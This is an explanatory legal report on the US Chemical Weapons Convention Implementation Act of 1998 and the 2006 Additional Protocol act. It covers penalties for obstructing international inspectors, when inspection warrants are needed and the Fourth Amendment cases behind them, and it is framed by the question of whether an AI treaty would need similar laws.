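# US penalties for obstructing international weapons inspectors, and whether an AI treaty would need similar laws

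## Why does it take a national law to make a private company admit international inspectors?

Two United States laws let international weapons inspectors onto private property and punish people who obstruct them. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 ("the 1998 act") carries out a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 ("the 2006 act") carries out an agreement on nuclear inspections. Both are implementing legislation, meaning national laws that carry out a treaty by imposing duties on people and companies inside the country. They matter for AI policy because private companies build the most capable AI systems, so a treaty limiting AI development would face the same problem that Congress wrote these two laws to solve.

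Treaties bind governments, but much of what inspectors need to see belongs to companies. A chemical manufacturer that turns inspectors away has not violated the treaty, because only its government agreed to it. Whether the government can make the manufacturer admit them depends on that country's own law.

### The promises governments made

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the ban, and its Technical Secretariat sends the inspectors. Checking compliance is awkward because many of the relevant chemicals have significant commercial uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that deals with private chemical sites, noted these uses when it revised its rules for American industry (BIS,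 2006).

The negotiators sorted the chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 includes agents such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which factories make in bulk for peaceful purposes. Under Article VI of the Convention, states may continue to make and use toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine. In return, each state must declare its relevant chemicals and facilities within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that state, and then every year. It must also give inspectors access to those facilities. An American company files its declaration, a report on its activities, with the US government, which passes the required data to the OPCW in The Hague.

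A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site to check that its activities match its declaration. The terms depend on the chemicals involved. For plants that make organic chemicals on none of the three lists, the Secretariat picks sites by weighted random selection and gives the government at least 120 hours' notice. The visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and no plant site receives more than two a year. A country can receive at most 20 inspections a year of these plants and Schedule 3 plants combined, and the limit is lower for countries with few declared sites.

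Article IX provides for challenge inspections, which are much more intrusive. A member that suspects a violation can request an inspection of any facility or location in another member country, declared or not. The inspected government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The government must then provide access within the requested perimeter no later than 108 hours after the team arrives. If it waited until then to establish its legal authority to provide that access, it would have only those four and a half days to do so.

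The host government can negotiate the details of this access. Under "managed access", it may cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. It must allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking account of any constitutional obligations on property rights or on searches and seizures, but it may not use those obligations to hide a violation. In the United States, those obligations include the law on search warrants.

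The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear activities under safeguards agreements, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive ones. An Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access than a basic safeguards agreement. Articles 4 to 6 of the Protocol govern IAEA entry to locations, which is called complementary access. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States had no duty to accept safeguards or the Protocol. In findings now printed in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, Congress described American implementation as "completely voluntary", a way to show commitment and encourage other countries to sign. The United States also kept the right to exclude locations and activities of direct national security significance. Only the government made this voluntary commitment, and a company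 with a location the IAEA wants to visit is not a party to the Protocol, just as a chemical plant is not a party to the Convention.

### Must a state punish obstruction?

Article VII of the Convention requires every member to adopt "the necessary measures to implement its obligations". In particular, each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids states to do, and must enact penal legislation to back the prohibition.

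That wording does not expressly cover obstruction. It requires states to enact penal laws against activities "prohibited to a State Party", and the central prohibitions, in Article I, are on making, keeping, transferring and using weapons. A plant manager who locks out an inspector does none of these things. The treaty deals with access elsewhere, as something the state must provide.

*Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note from the OPCW's Director-General to members, says the duty to enact penal legislation relates "first and foremost - but not exclusively" to Article I. It lists other acts that some members had deemed it necessary to punish, including refusing access to a site, obstructing verification and damaging inspectors' seals. The phrasing suggests a choice by those members more than a requirement of the treaty. Still, the general duty in Article VII gives states a reason to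 punish such acts, since a state that owes access but cannot compel it relies on the goodwill of every plant owner in the country. States also have a choice about the form of the penalty, because the Director-General counted both administrative and criminal sanctions as penal legislation.

Many governments were slow to take even the basic legal steps. By November 1998, more than 18 months after the Convention took effect, only 40 of its 119 members had told the OPCW what laws or administrative measures they had adopted. The Secretariat judged that 26 of the texts it had reviewed were comprehensive enough to work.

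### Why ratification does not bind an American company

The US Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", but ratification alone does not always make a treaty enforceable in US courts. Since 1829, the Supreme Court has distinguished self-executing treaties, which become federal law automatically when the country ratifies them, from non-self-executing treaties, which commit the United States internationally but which courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a statute.

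The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder. The police had not told him of his treaty right to have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, and had to reconsider their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the ruling. Texas's highest criminal court refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

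Nobody in the case disputed that the United States had an international obligation. The question was whether that obligation was also law inside Texas, and the Court looked for the answer in the wording of the treaties. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, and noted that the article does not say the United States "shall" or "must" comply with a ruling.

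The Chemical Weapons Convention repeatedly uses "shall", so in that respect its wording is stronger than that of Article 94. But the "shall" applies to the "State Party", and Article VII tells each state to adopt measures "in accordance with its constitutional processes", a plain reference to future legislation. The Director-General's 1998 note describes the Convention as not self-executing. Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014), a legal commentary, says Congress passed the 1998 act for that reason.

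*Medellín* also held that the President could not turn a non-self-executing treaty obligation into domestic law by memorandum, because that is Congress's role. A president may still pursue compliance by other lawful means, and could presumably ask a company to let inspectors in. But if the company refuses, such a treaty gives the president nothing to enforce against it.

The Convention refers to a "State Party", but the U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) refers to a "person", which it defines to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and public or private institutions. The act also protects companies by letting them sue the United States if an OPCW inspector's actions amount to taking their property without just compensation, and the government may not plead sovereign immunity. Congress can also enact less than the treaty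 calls for, because American courts apply a later statute over a conflicting treaty provision, even if this puts the United States in breach of the treaty.

### Where Congress gets the power

Congress can legislate only under powers that the Constitution gives it, and the states are mostly responsible for ordinary crime. Two of Congress's powers could most obviously support a law that carries out a treaty.

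One possible source of Congress's authority is the treaty power. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Missouri challenged a federal law protecting migratory birds, which Congress had passed to carry out a treaty with Britain. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that if a treaty is valid, there can be "no dispute about the validity of the statute" that carries it out. Read broadly, this rule allows Congress to do under a treaty what it could not do without one. The other possible source is the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate interstate and foreign commerce. That easily covers a plant that makes chemicals for sale across the country.

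The issue came up again after Carol Anne Bond tried to poison her husband's lover by spreading toxic chemicals on the woman's doorknob and in other places. The woman suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229 of the 1998 act, which makes it a crime to possess or use a chemical weapon. The act's wording supported the charge. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes, and it treats such a chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose.

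All nine justices sided with Bond on June 2, 2014 (SCOTUSblog, *Bond v. United States*). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in *Bond v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2014), reasoned that the law's definition of "chemical weapon" was so broad that it was ambiguous, so he turned to the term's ordinary meaning. The government's reading would have turned a law about war, assassination and terrorism into a federal anti-poisoning code that covered even the simplest assaults. Congress normally leaves the policing of local crime to the states, and the majority wanted a clearer sign that it had meant to intervene here.

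The Court decided the case without settling the constitutional question, so *Missouri v. Holland* still stands. According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, only three justices (Clarence Thomas, Antonin Scalia and Samuel Alito) would have recognised limits on the treaty power that courts can enforce. Scalia and Thomas would also have narrowed Congress's power to pass laws carrying out treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) points out that the justices did not consider the Commerce Clause, which was not before them.

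The practical risk to inspections looks modest. In *Bond*, prosecutors applied the weapons offense to a domestic quarrel. The inspection provisions apply mainly to businesses that handle listed or high-volume chemicals, so Congress could probably defend them as regulation of commerce even if a later Court narrowed *Missouri v. Holland*. *Bond* matters more as a warning about drafting, because a court may read a broadly worded treaty statute narrowly when the statute reaches into matters that states usually handle.

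### Dates and agencies

The Senate consented to the Convention in April 1997, with conditions. The United States ratified it on April 25, and it took effect four days later. The country's initial declarations were due at the end of May. But Congress did not pass the 1998 act until October 21, 1998, as Division I of an omnibus spending law, and BIS did not issue its first regulations for industry until December 30, 1999. The 2006 BIS rule refers to initial declarations for Schedule 1 facilities submitted in February 2000, more than two and a half years after the treaty deadline. In the meantime, the United States owed the OPCW information about private industry, but companies had no working legal duty to supply it.

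For the nuclear agreement, the government put the law in place before the agreement took effect. The United States signed its Additional Protocol on June 12, 1998. President Bush signed the 2006 act into law on December 18, 2006, and assigned the agencies their tasks by executive order in February 2008. The Protocol entered into force for the United States on January 6, 2009.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the State Department serves as the US "National Authority", the single point of contact that each member must set up. It coordinates with the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy and with the Attorney General. Companies mostly deal with Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the industry regulations, collects declarations, escorts inspectors at private sites, obtains warrants when necessary and investigates violations.

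More agencies share the nuclear work. State, Defense, Commerce, Energy, the Attorney General and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, each issue and enforce rules for their own areas. Commerce again seeks the warrants for locations under its regulations. Under the 2006 act, as codified, IAEA inspectors need the US government's authorization for complementary access anywhere in the country, and a US agency must first give written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge.

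## What does the 1998 act make an offense, and what is the punishment?

The 1998 act creates two offenses to support inspections. Section 306 covers obstructing inspectors, and section 405 covers records and reports. Section 501 sets the penalties for both, and section 502 lets federal courts order people to comply. Prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the separate ban on making or using chemical weapons, and violating that ban is a much more serious crime.

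### Obstructing an inspection

Section 306 makes it an offense to willfully refuse or fail to permit entry or inspection, or to "disrupt, delay, or otherwise impede" an inspection that the act authorizes. The offense applies to state governments and foreign government agencies in the United States as well as to private parties.

The offense covers more than locking inspectors out. A manager who lets them into the plant but keeps them out of the control room has still failed to permit inspection. Delay matters because inspections have time limits. If a visit is limited to 24 hours, a manager who spends six hours looking for keys uses up a quarter of it.

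A plant that fully complies with the Convention still commits the offense if it willfully refuses an authorized inspection. The government does not have to show that the site was hiding anything.

The offense applies only to "authorized" inspections. The State Department must approve the inspection and give written notice to the owner and the operator, and the inspectors must show their credentials. Because an owner may also withhold consent, refusing an inspection is normally an offense only after a judge has issued a warrant.

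### Failing to keep records or file reports

Section 405 makes it an offense to willfully fail or refuse to keep a required record, submit a required report or notice to the US government, or let officials see or copy certain records. It fits a missing declaration better than a false one, which prosecutors can pursue under other laws.

Most of the detailed duties come from regulations. Congress told the executive branch to require records and reports from anyone who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a chemical covered by the Convention, but to collect only the minimum the OPCW needs. It also barred some demands, such as requiring a company to report a mixture for routine inspection purposes if the mixture contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. A company that leaves such a mixture out of its declaration has not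 broken section 405.

The duty to give access to records oddly applies only to records that are "exempt from disclosure" under the act, which means confidential business information that the government must not release in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. Read literally, the act makes it an offense for a company to withhold a confidential record but not an ordinary one.

Commerce closed this gap in its enforcement rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719*, which covers any record that the act or the regulations require a company to keep, including exempt ones. The State Department's rule, *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), keeps Congress's narrower wording.

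Commerce's version is probably closer to what Congress intended, because another section of the act calls for regulations requiring companies to give access to their records generally. But an agency cannot broaden an offense that Congress has defined, and section 501 penalizes only violations of sections 306 and 405. A company accused of withholding an ordinary record would therefore have a serious argument that the act does not make this punishable.

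The gap may be small in practice. The act's definition of confidential business information can cover the types and quantities of chemicals a plant uses and its commercial sales and shipments, which are much of what a company has to record. If the refusal happens during an inspection, the government could also use section 306, since inspections can extend to records and files.

### What does "willfully" mean?

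Both offenses require willfulness, which the act does not define. The leading criminal case on the term is *Bryan v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 1998, four months before Congress passed the act. Sillasse Bryan had other people buy pistols in Ohio and resold them on street corners in Brooklyn without a federal dealer's license. Bryan argued that prosecutors had to prove knowledge of the licensing requirement. The Court held that, to show willfulness, prosecutors had to prove that Bryan knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that Bryan knew which law it broke.

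If courts applied *Bryan* to section 306, prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a plant manager knew it was illegal to turn the inspectors away. They would not have to prove that the manager had heard of the 1998 act. A copy of the warrant and a warning from the BIS escort at the gate would be strong evidence that the manager knew that refusing was illegal. A manager who sincerely believed, on a lawyer's advice, that the warrant did not cover a particular building would have a real defense.

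In a records case, the defense could argue for a stricter test. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the case of an airline pilot who had stopped filing tax returns, the Court required proof that the defendant knew of the specific legal duty. The Court explained in *Bryan* that such tax cases involve highly technical laws, which might catch people engaged in apparently innocent conduct. Reporting rules that depend on chemical lists and concentration thresholds are somewhat similar. But *Cheek* would not help a company that considers treaty inspections unconstitutional. John Cheek had argued that the tax laws were unconstitutional, and the Court held that this was no defense because a person who makes that claim usually knows what the law requires.

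For criminal punishment, section 501(b) also requires that the person violate section 306 or 405 "knowingly". In *Bryan*, the Court explained that this word usually requires only knowledge of the facts. Here, that would include knowing that the people at the gate are inspectors. If "willfully" already requires knowledge that the conduct is illegal, "knowingly" adds very little to what prosecutors must prove.

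The word may matter more because it distinguishes criminal penalties from civil ones. In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), a civil case about credit reporting, the Supreme Court read "willfully" to include reckless violations. If the same reading applies here, the government could fine a company that recklessly ignored its duties, but a criminal conviction would require actual knowledge. That interpretation is plausible, but it relies on an analogy with a very different law.

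The agencies were careless with the word "willfully" in their regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's civil penalty provision applies it to refusing entry but not to disrupting or delaying an inspection. The State Department's rule applies it to disruption and delay in the civil provision but not in the criminal one. Neither omission should change the law, because the statute applies "willfully" to all of this conduct.

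Prosecutors can charge a company as well as the individuals involved, though only the individuals can go to prison. Federal courts generally hold a corporation responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

### The penalties

| Offense | Civil maximum as enacted | Civil maximum in 2026 | Is each day a separate violation? | Maximum prison term |
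|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructing an inspection (section 306) | $25,000 | $48,119 | Yes | One year |
| Records and reports (section 405) | $5,000 | $9,624 | No | One year |

The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* still lists the amounts Congress enacted, but a separate law requires agencies to adjust civil penalties for inflation every year. The current amounts come from the Department of Commerce's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation*, published on December 30, 2024. The eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* showed them still in force on August 6, 2026, and the State Department's rule listed the same two figures a week later.

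The penalties did not increase for 2026 because the previous year's government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data needed to calculate the increase. Russell Vought (2026), who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, therefore told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using their 2025 amounts.

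As late as April 2026, BIS's rule still listed the maximum penalties as $25,000 and $5,000, just over half the adjusted amounts. The Department of State, which issues the penalty orders, applies the adjusted amounts to every penalty it assesses after they take effect, even if the violation happened earlier. The increases have only kept up with inflation, so the maximum is worth roughly what it was in 1998.

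The daily count applies only to obstruction. A company that fails to file a declaration faces one penalty of up to $9,624, however late the declaration is, although the government could treat each missing declaration as a separate violation. The daily count also applies only to civil penalties, because Congress put it in the paragraph that sets them.

For criminal fines, section 501(b) refers to the general rules in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which class an offense with a one-year maximum sentence as a Class A misdemeanor. If no one dies, 18 U.S.C. 3571 allows a fine of up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization. A court can exceed those limits by fining up to twice the financial gain from the offense or twice the loss it caused someone. The $250,000 and $500,000 fines in BIS's rule are felony maximums, listed in a note on unlawful imports.

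Obstruction is a minor crime compared with others in the same act. A person who makes or uses a chemical weapon can be imprisoned for any number of years, or sentenced to life in prison or death if someone dies as a result. Someone convicted of that crime can also lose the right to export goods, a sanction the act does not attach to obstruction. Even a government employee who willfully leaks a company's confidential information can get five years in prison, while a manager who locks the inspectors out can get at most one. Congress was plainly worried about trade secrets, since the act has far more text on compensating companies for leaks and sanctioning foreigners who exploit them than on punishing companies that obstruct inspections.

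A company that imports a Schedule 1 chemical without giving BIS at least 45 days' notice violates rules made under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The maximum civil penalty under that law is $377,700 per violation, nearly eight times the daily maximum for obstructing an inspection.

### How a civil case works

BIS investigates suspected violations but cannot impose the penalty itself. Its Office of Export Enforcement may first send the company a letter of intent to charge, with a draft notice and a proposed order, and give it time to discuss a settlement. If the company and BIS do not settle, BIS asks the State Department to open a case. The Secretary of State then issues a Notice of Violation and Assessment, which sets out the alleged facts, the law and the proposed penalty.

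The act gives the company 15 days from the date of the notice to request a hearing. The State Department's rule sets the same deadline, while BIS's rule allows 15 business days from the postmark, so a cautious company would go by the shorter deadline. If the company does nothing, the Secretary signs the order and the company loses its right to appeal.

A company that requests a hearing gets another 30 days to answer the allegations one by one. Any allegation it doesn't deny counts as admitted, and it generally gives up any defense it leaves out.

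An administrative law judge, an official who decides cases within the executive branch, then hears the evidence. The hearing normally takes place in Washington behind closed doors, with lawyers from Commerce representing the government. The judge can issue subpoenas and consider evidence that a court would exclude, and needs to find only that a violation more likely than not occurred. When setting the penalty, the judge must consider how serious the violation was, how culpable the company was, its past violations, its ability to pay and whether it has an internal compliance program.

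The judge's decision becomes final after 30 days unless the Secretary of State changes or cancels it. Either side has seven days to request this review, and the Secretary can decline without giving reasons. If the Secretary takes the case, the Commerce Department reads the written arguments and recommends an outcome. This is awkward because Commerce also investigated the company and argued the case against it.

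The company can get an independent review only after this, by petitioning a federal court of appeals within 30 days. It can file in the District of Columbia or in a circuit where it resides or does business. If it loses and still does not pay, the government can sue to collect, and the company can no longer dispute the penalty. The government can also deduct the penalty from any money it owes the company.

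The two sides can settle at almost any stage, but a settlement covers only the civil case. The Justice Department decides separately whether to prosecute. BIS's rule also provides for posting the notices, settlements and final orders online once a case is over.

A company might argue that the procedure is unconstitutional. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The Court relied heavily on the similarity between securities fraud and common-law fraud. It left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed an agency to impose workplace safety penalties without a jury. Refusing entry to a treaty inspector has no obvious common-law equivalent, so it looks closer to the workplace safety cases. A company facing a large penalty would still have good reason to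 raise the objection.

### Court orders, and a 30-day refusal

A contested civil case can take months, while an inspection may last a day. Section 502 gives the government a quicker way to get inspectors inside, by letting it ask a federal district court to stop a violation of section 306 or 405, or to compel any action that the act or the Convention requires. A company that defies the court's order can be held in contempt, and the limits in section 501 do not apply to contempt fines.

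Under section 502, a court could also order a company to open an ordinary record to officials if the regulations require it, even if withholding the record is not punishable under section 405. A company could not hold off the inspectors by filing for bankruptcy, because Congress amended the bankruptcy law so that a filing does not block this kind of enforcement. A filing can still delay the collection of a money judgment.

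If a chemical company refuses a routine inspection, a judge issues a warrant, and the company keeps inspectors out for another 30 days, each day is a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty would be 30 × $48,119 = $1,443,570. At the 1998 rate, it would have been $750,000.

That calculation assumes there was an authorized inspection to obstruct on each of the 30 days. But the warrant must state the latest date and time at which the inspection may close. If that deadline came five days in, the company could argue that its violation ended then, which would reduce the maximum to $240,595. To reach the full amount, the government would probably need a warrant with an unusually long window, or a series of new ones, and inspectors willing to wait.

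The administrative law judge could also set a much lower figure in light of the company's circumstances. Prosecutors could separately bring a misdemeanor charge, which would normally carry a fine of up to $200,000 for the company and up to a year in prison for the manager responsible. A large chemical producer could afford both sums. It would probably worry more about a court order enforceable through contempt, and its managers would probably worry more about prison.

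## When may a company or the government lawfully refuse an inspection?

Sections 305 and 306 of the 1998 act appear to contradict each other. Section 306 makes it an offense to willfully refuse an authorized inspection, but section 305, as enacted, lets the owner or person in charge of a site withhold consent "for any reason or no reason".

The most natural way to reconcile them is by timing. When the government first asks, the company may refuse. The government must then ask a judge for a warrant, and if the judge issues one, refusing again is an offense. A company that consents at the start is also liable if it later obstructs the inspection, because its consent allows the inspection to go ahead without a warrant.

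### When does a refusal become an offense?

A company does not violate section 306 by refusing an inspection if it has not consented and the government has no warrant. Section 306 covers only inspections "authorized by this Act", and section 303 requires the State Department to authorize each inspection "in accordance with the requirements of this title". Those requirements include section 305, under which the government must ask for consent and, if the company withholds it, "first obtain" a warrant.

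A harsher reading has some support in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 716*, the rule on routine inspections. Under its table of steps before a visit, the State Department sends the owner a written notice and an "inspection authorization" within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, before the company has answered the request for consent. A prosecutor could argue that the inspection is authorized from that moment, and that a company commits the offense as soon as it refuses.

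That argument is weak because it would criminalize the choice that section 305 gives the owner. Section 302 calls that choice a right, which the government may not give up when it agrees with the OPCW on inspection procedures for a site. The Bureau of Industry and Security also calls it a right in the rule that contains the table. In a case about housing inspections, the Supreme Court held that the government cannot convict people for insisting on a warrant when the Constitution entitles them to one.

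Still, no court appears to have ruled on how the two sections fit together, and the agencies' regulations don't settle the question. The State Department's rule and the enforcement rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both copy the wording of section 306 without explaining when a refusal becomes an offense. The closest thing to confirmation is in Part 716, where the only consequence of withholding consent is that BIS will seek a warrant.

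A manager who consents to a routine inspection agrees to give the inspectors access to all the areas, items, records and interviews they need for their task, except information under arms export controls. The leader of the US escort team decides whether a request is reasonable. Once the company has consented, refusing a reasonable request can therefore count as obstruction.

Neither the act nor the rule covers a company that withdraws its consent entirely partway through an inspection. In ordinary search cases, people can usually withdraw consent before the search is over. If a company did so, the government would be wise to get a warrant before considering penalties.

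### From notice to warrant in a routine inspection

Only sites above certain size thresholds face routine inspections. The thresholds and the notice period depend on the chemicals involved.

| Type of site | Amount that makes it subject to routine inspection | OPCW's notice to the US government | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | More than 100 grams produced in a year | 24 hours before the team reaches the United States | Set by an agreement for the site |
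| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kilograms, 1 metric ton or 10 metric tons, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | More than 200 metric tons produced in a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | More than 200 metric tons produced in a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |

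After the State Department sends its notice, BIS asks the company whether it consents. The company has four hours to answer, and BIS treats silence as a refusal. If the State Department takes its full six hours and the company its full four, BIS has 110 hours to get a warrant before inspectors reach a Schedule 3 plant, or 38 hours for a Schedule 2 plant. A 1999 executive order by President Bill Clinton authorizes the Secretary of Commerce to obtain and execute these warrants.

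The warrant is an administrative one, meaning that it can rest on neutral selection criteria without any suspicion of a crime. The company does not normally take part, because section 305 makes the proceedings *ex parte*, with only the government present, unless the government asks for something else. The judge must "promptly issue" the warrant if the government's affidavit shows:

- that the Convention is in force for the United States
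- that the site has to report data under the act and is subject to routine inspection
- that the inspection has the purpose the act allows for that type of site, such as checking a declaration
- which items, documents and areas the inspectors want to search
- that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year, unless it is a Schedule 1 facility
- that the visit would not push the national total above 20, if it is a Schedule 3 plant or makes other organic chemicals
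- that the OPCW followed the Convention's procedures in choosing the site
- the earliest start and latest finish
- that the visit will stay within the Convention's time limits, unless the company agrees to a longer one.

The standard for proper selection also varies by type of facility. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, the affidavit must show that the OPCW picked the site at random, with weightings for geography and for what it knows about each site. For Schedule 1 and 2 facilities, it must show that the OPCW considered the risk that the chemicals and the facility pose to the Convention.

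The government does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong. A judge who receives a complete affidavit has little room to refuse a warrant, so a company that withholds consent from a properly selected inspection will probably gain a day or two and a warrant that defines what the inspectors may see. The warrant must cover the same matters as the affidavit and name the inspectors if the government knows who they are.

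### Challenge inspections need evidence of a violation

A challenge inspection can take place at a site that has never handled a listed chemical, and the State Department can choose when to notify the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on these inspections gives the company four hours to respond. If the company refuses, BIS helps the Justice Department apply for a criminal search warrant.

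This warrant is much harder to get. Under the U.S. Code, it requires probable cause, a statement under oath, and a specific description of the place to search and the things to seize. The government must give the judge:

- the OPCW's information on why it is inspecting this site, and anything else that bears on whether the choice is reasonable
- the length and scope of the inspection, including the areas, records and samples involved
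- the evidence or reasons that the accusing country provided
- any other evidence of probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act or is violating it
- the names of the inspectors and their American escorts.

A foreign government might suspect an American plant because of a spy's report, but may not want to tell an American judge how it knows. Without that detail, the judge may find the evidence too weak. The Convention sets a much lower standard for allowing an inspection, so some requests could be valid under the treaty and still fail in an American court.

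In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a Justice Department statement to a Senate subcommittee, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Shiffrin argued that the United States would remain in full compliance with the Convention if the Constitution blocked a search. He based this on the Convention's provision that a government may take account of its constitutional obligations when it grants access.

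The constitutional scholar Ronald Rotunda (1998) was less confident. He pointed out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that a government may not use those obligations to conceal a violation, and that nobody can tell whether it is concealing one until the inspectors get in. Shiffrin's reading fits the text better when an independent judge has refused a warrant in good faith. But even a lawful refusal would leave the accusing country suspicious and give other members a reason to doubt that American sites are open to inspection.

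### Why the Constitution requires a warrant

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for warrants. It was long unclear how these rules applied to inspectors checking for faulty wiring rather than looking for a criminal, until the Supreme Court answered the question in two decisions on the same day in 1967.

San Francisco charged Roland Camara with a crime for refusing to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, the Supreme Court held that he had a right to insist on a warrant and that the city could not convict him for doing so. The Court also made warrants easier to get by allowing inspectors to show probable cause based on reasonable standards for inspecting an area, such as the age of its buildings, without evidence about any particular home. In *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court extended the warrant requirement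 to the parts of business premises closed to the public, and overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to open his warehouse to a fire inspector.

*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied the rule to federal workplace safety inspections. Congress had let inspectors enter businesses without a warrant, and an Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor turned an inspector away. The Court sided with the contractor, but it again allowed warrants based on a general inspection plan with neutral criteria. The affidavit for a routine chemical inspection closely follows that model.

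The warrant requirement has an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court allowed warrantless inspections of mines, and in *New York v. Burger* (1987) it did the same for a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars. Under *Burger*, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must be certain and regular enough to take the place of a warrant, which means it must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion.

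The Justice Department argued that regulation reduced chemical manufacturers' expectation of privacy, and listed four major environmental laws that apply to most of the plants the United States expected to declare. It used this argument to support administrative warrants for routine inspections, and sought the power to conduct warrantless inspections only in emergencies.

That caution looks wiser since *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, and an owner who refused could face up to six months in jail. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority also kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. It observed that the Court had recognized only four such industries (liquor sales,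 firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards), and chemical manufacturing is not one of them.

The warrant procedure in section 305 satisfies *Patel*, which expressly allowed officers to get a warrant without the owner present. Section 405, which makes it an offense to withhold records, is more open to challenge because it does not mention consent or warrants. If officials demanded records outside an inspection and then sought a penalty for refusal, the company could argue that it was entitled to an independent review first.

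### The dispute before ratification

The warrant rules came out of a long argument in which some of the treaty's supporters wanted many inspections to need no warrant. Jerry Stockton, of the contractor BDM International, worked with the legal scholar Barry Kellman and Edward Tanzman of Argonne National Laboratory on a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992) treated Schedule 1 and 2 plants as closely regulated, so that routine inspections could go ahead without warrants. It extended this to challenge inspections of declared sites, because a judge who refused a warrant there could put the United States in breach of the treaty.

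Out of the same concern, the study also proposed requiring companies with national security contracts or licenses to waive their constitutional rights against inspection. Courts could not issue injunctions to stop inspections, but companies whose rights the inspectors had violated would receive money afterward. To soften this, the study recommended barring prosecutors from using what the inspectors found. It also suggested that the treaty's penal laws could cover only the weapons bans, not failure to cooperate with inspectors, which would have made an offense like section 306 unnecessary.

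Rotunda disputed nearly all of this. He argued that the closely regulated exception could not apply to a treaty whose inspectors might enter a soap factory or a private garage. The mining law in *Dewey* required regular inspections of every mine and set out the safety standards in advance. If a mine operator refused entry, the government had to go to court, where the operator could argue against the search. Rotunda found none of these protections in the Convention. He also cited *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to photograph the company's site from the air but recognized that the company had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its buildings.

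Rotunda objected to replacing injunctions with damages, arguing that paying someone after an unconstitutional search does not make the search constitutional. He thought Congress could not avoid the problem by taking away the courts' power to stop such searches. On contract waivers, he asked whether the government could also make public housing tenants give up their right to a jury trial.

Some of Rotunda's arguments went too far. He relied on *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Court struck down Georgia's drug tests for political candidates partly because candidates could easily avoid detection. The Convention lets inspectors check trucks leaving a site during a challenge inspection but exempts personal passenger cars, and Rotunda suggested that such loopholes might make the whole search regime unreasonable. That overstates the effect of the exemption, since inspectors can find a production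 line at a site without searching cars. Rotunda also wanted a warrant based on probable cause for every inspection. *Barlow's*, his main authority, supports requiring a warrant but allows it to be based on neutral criteria.

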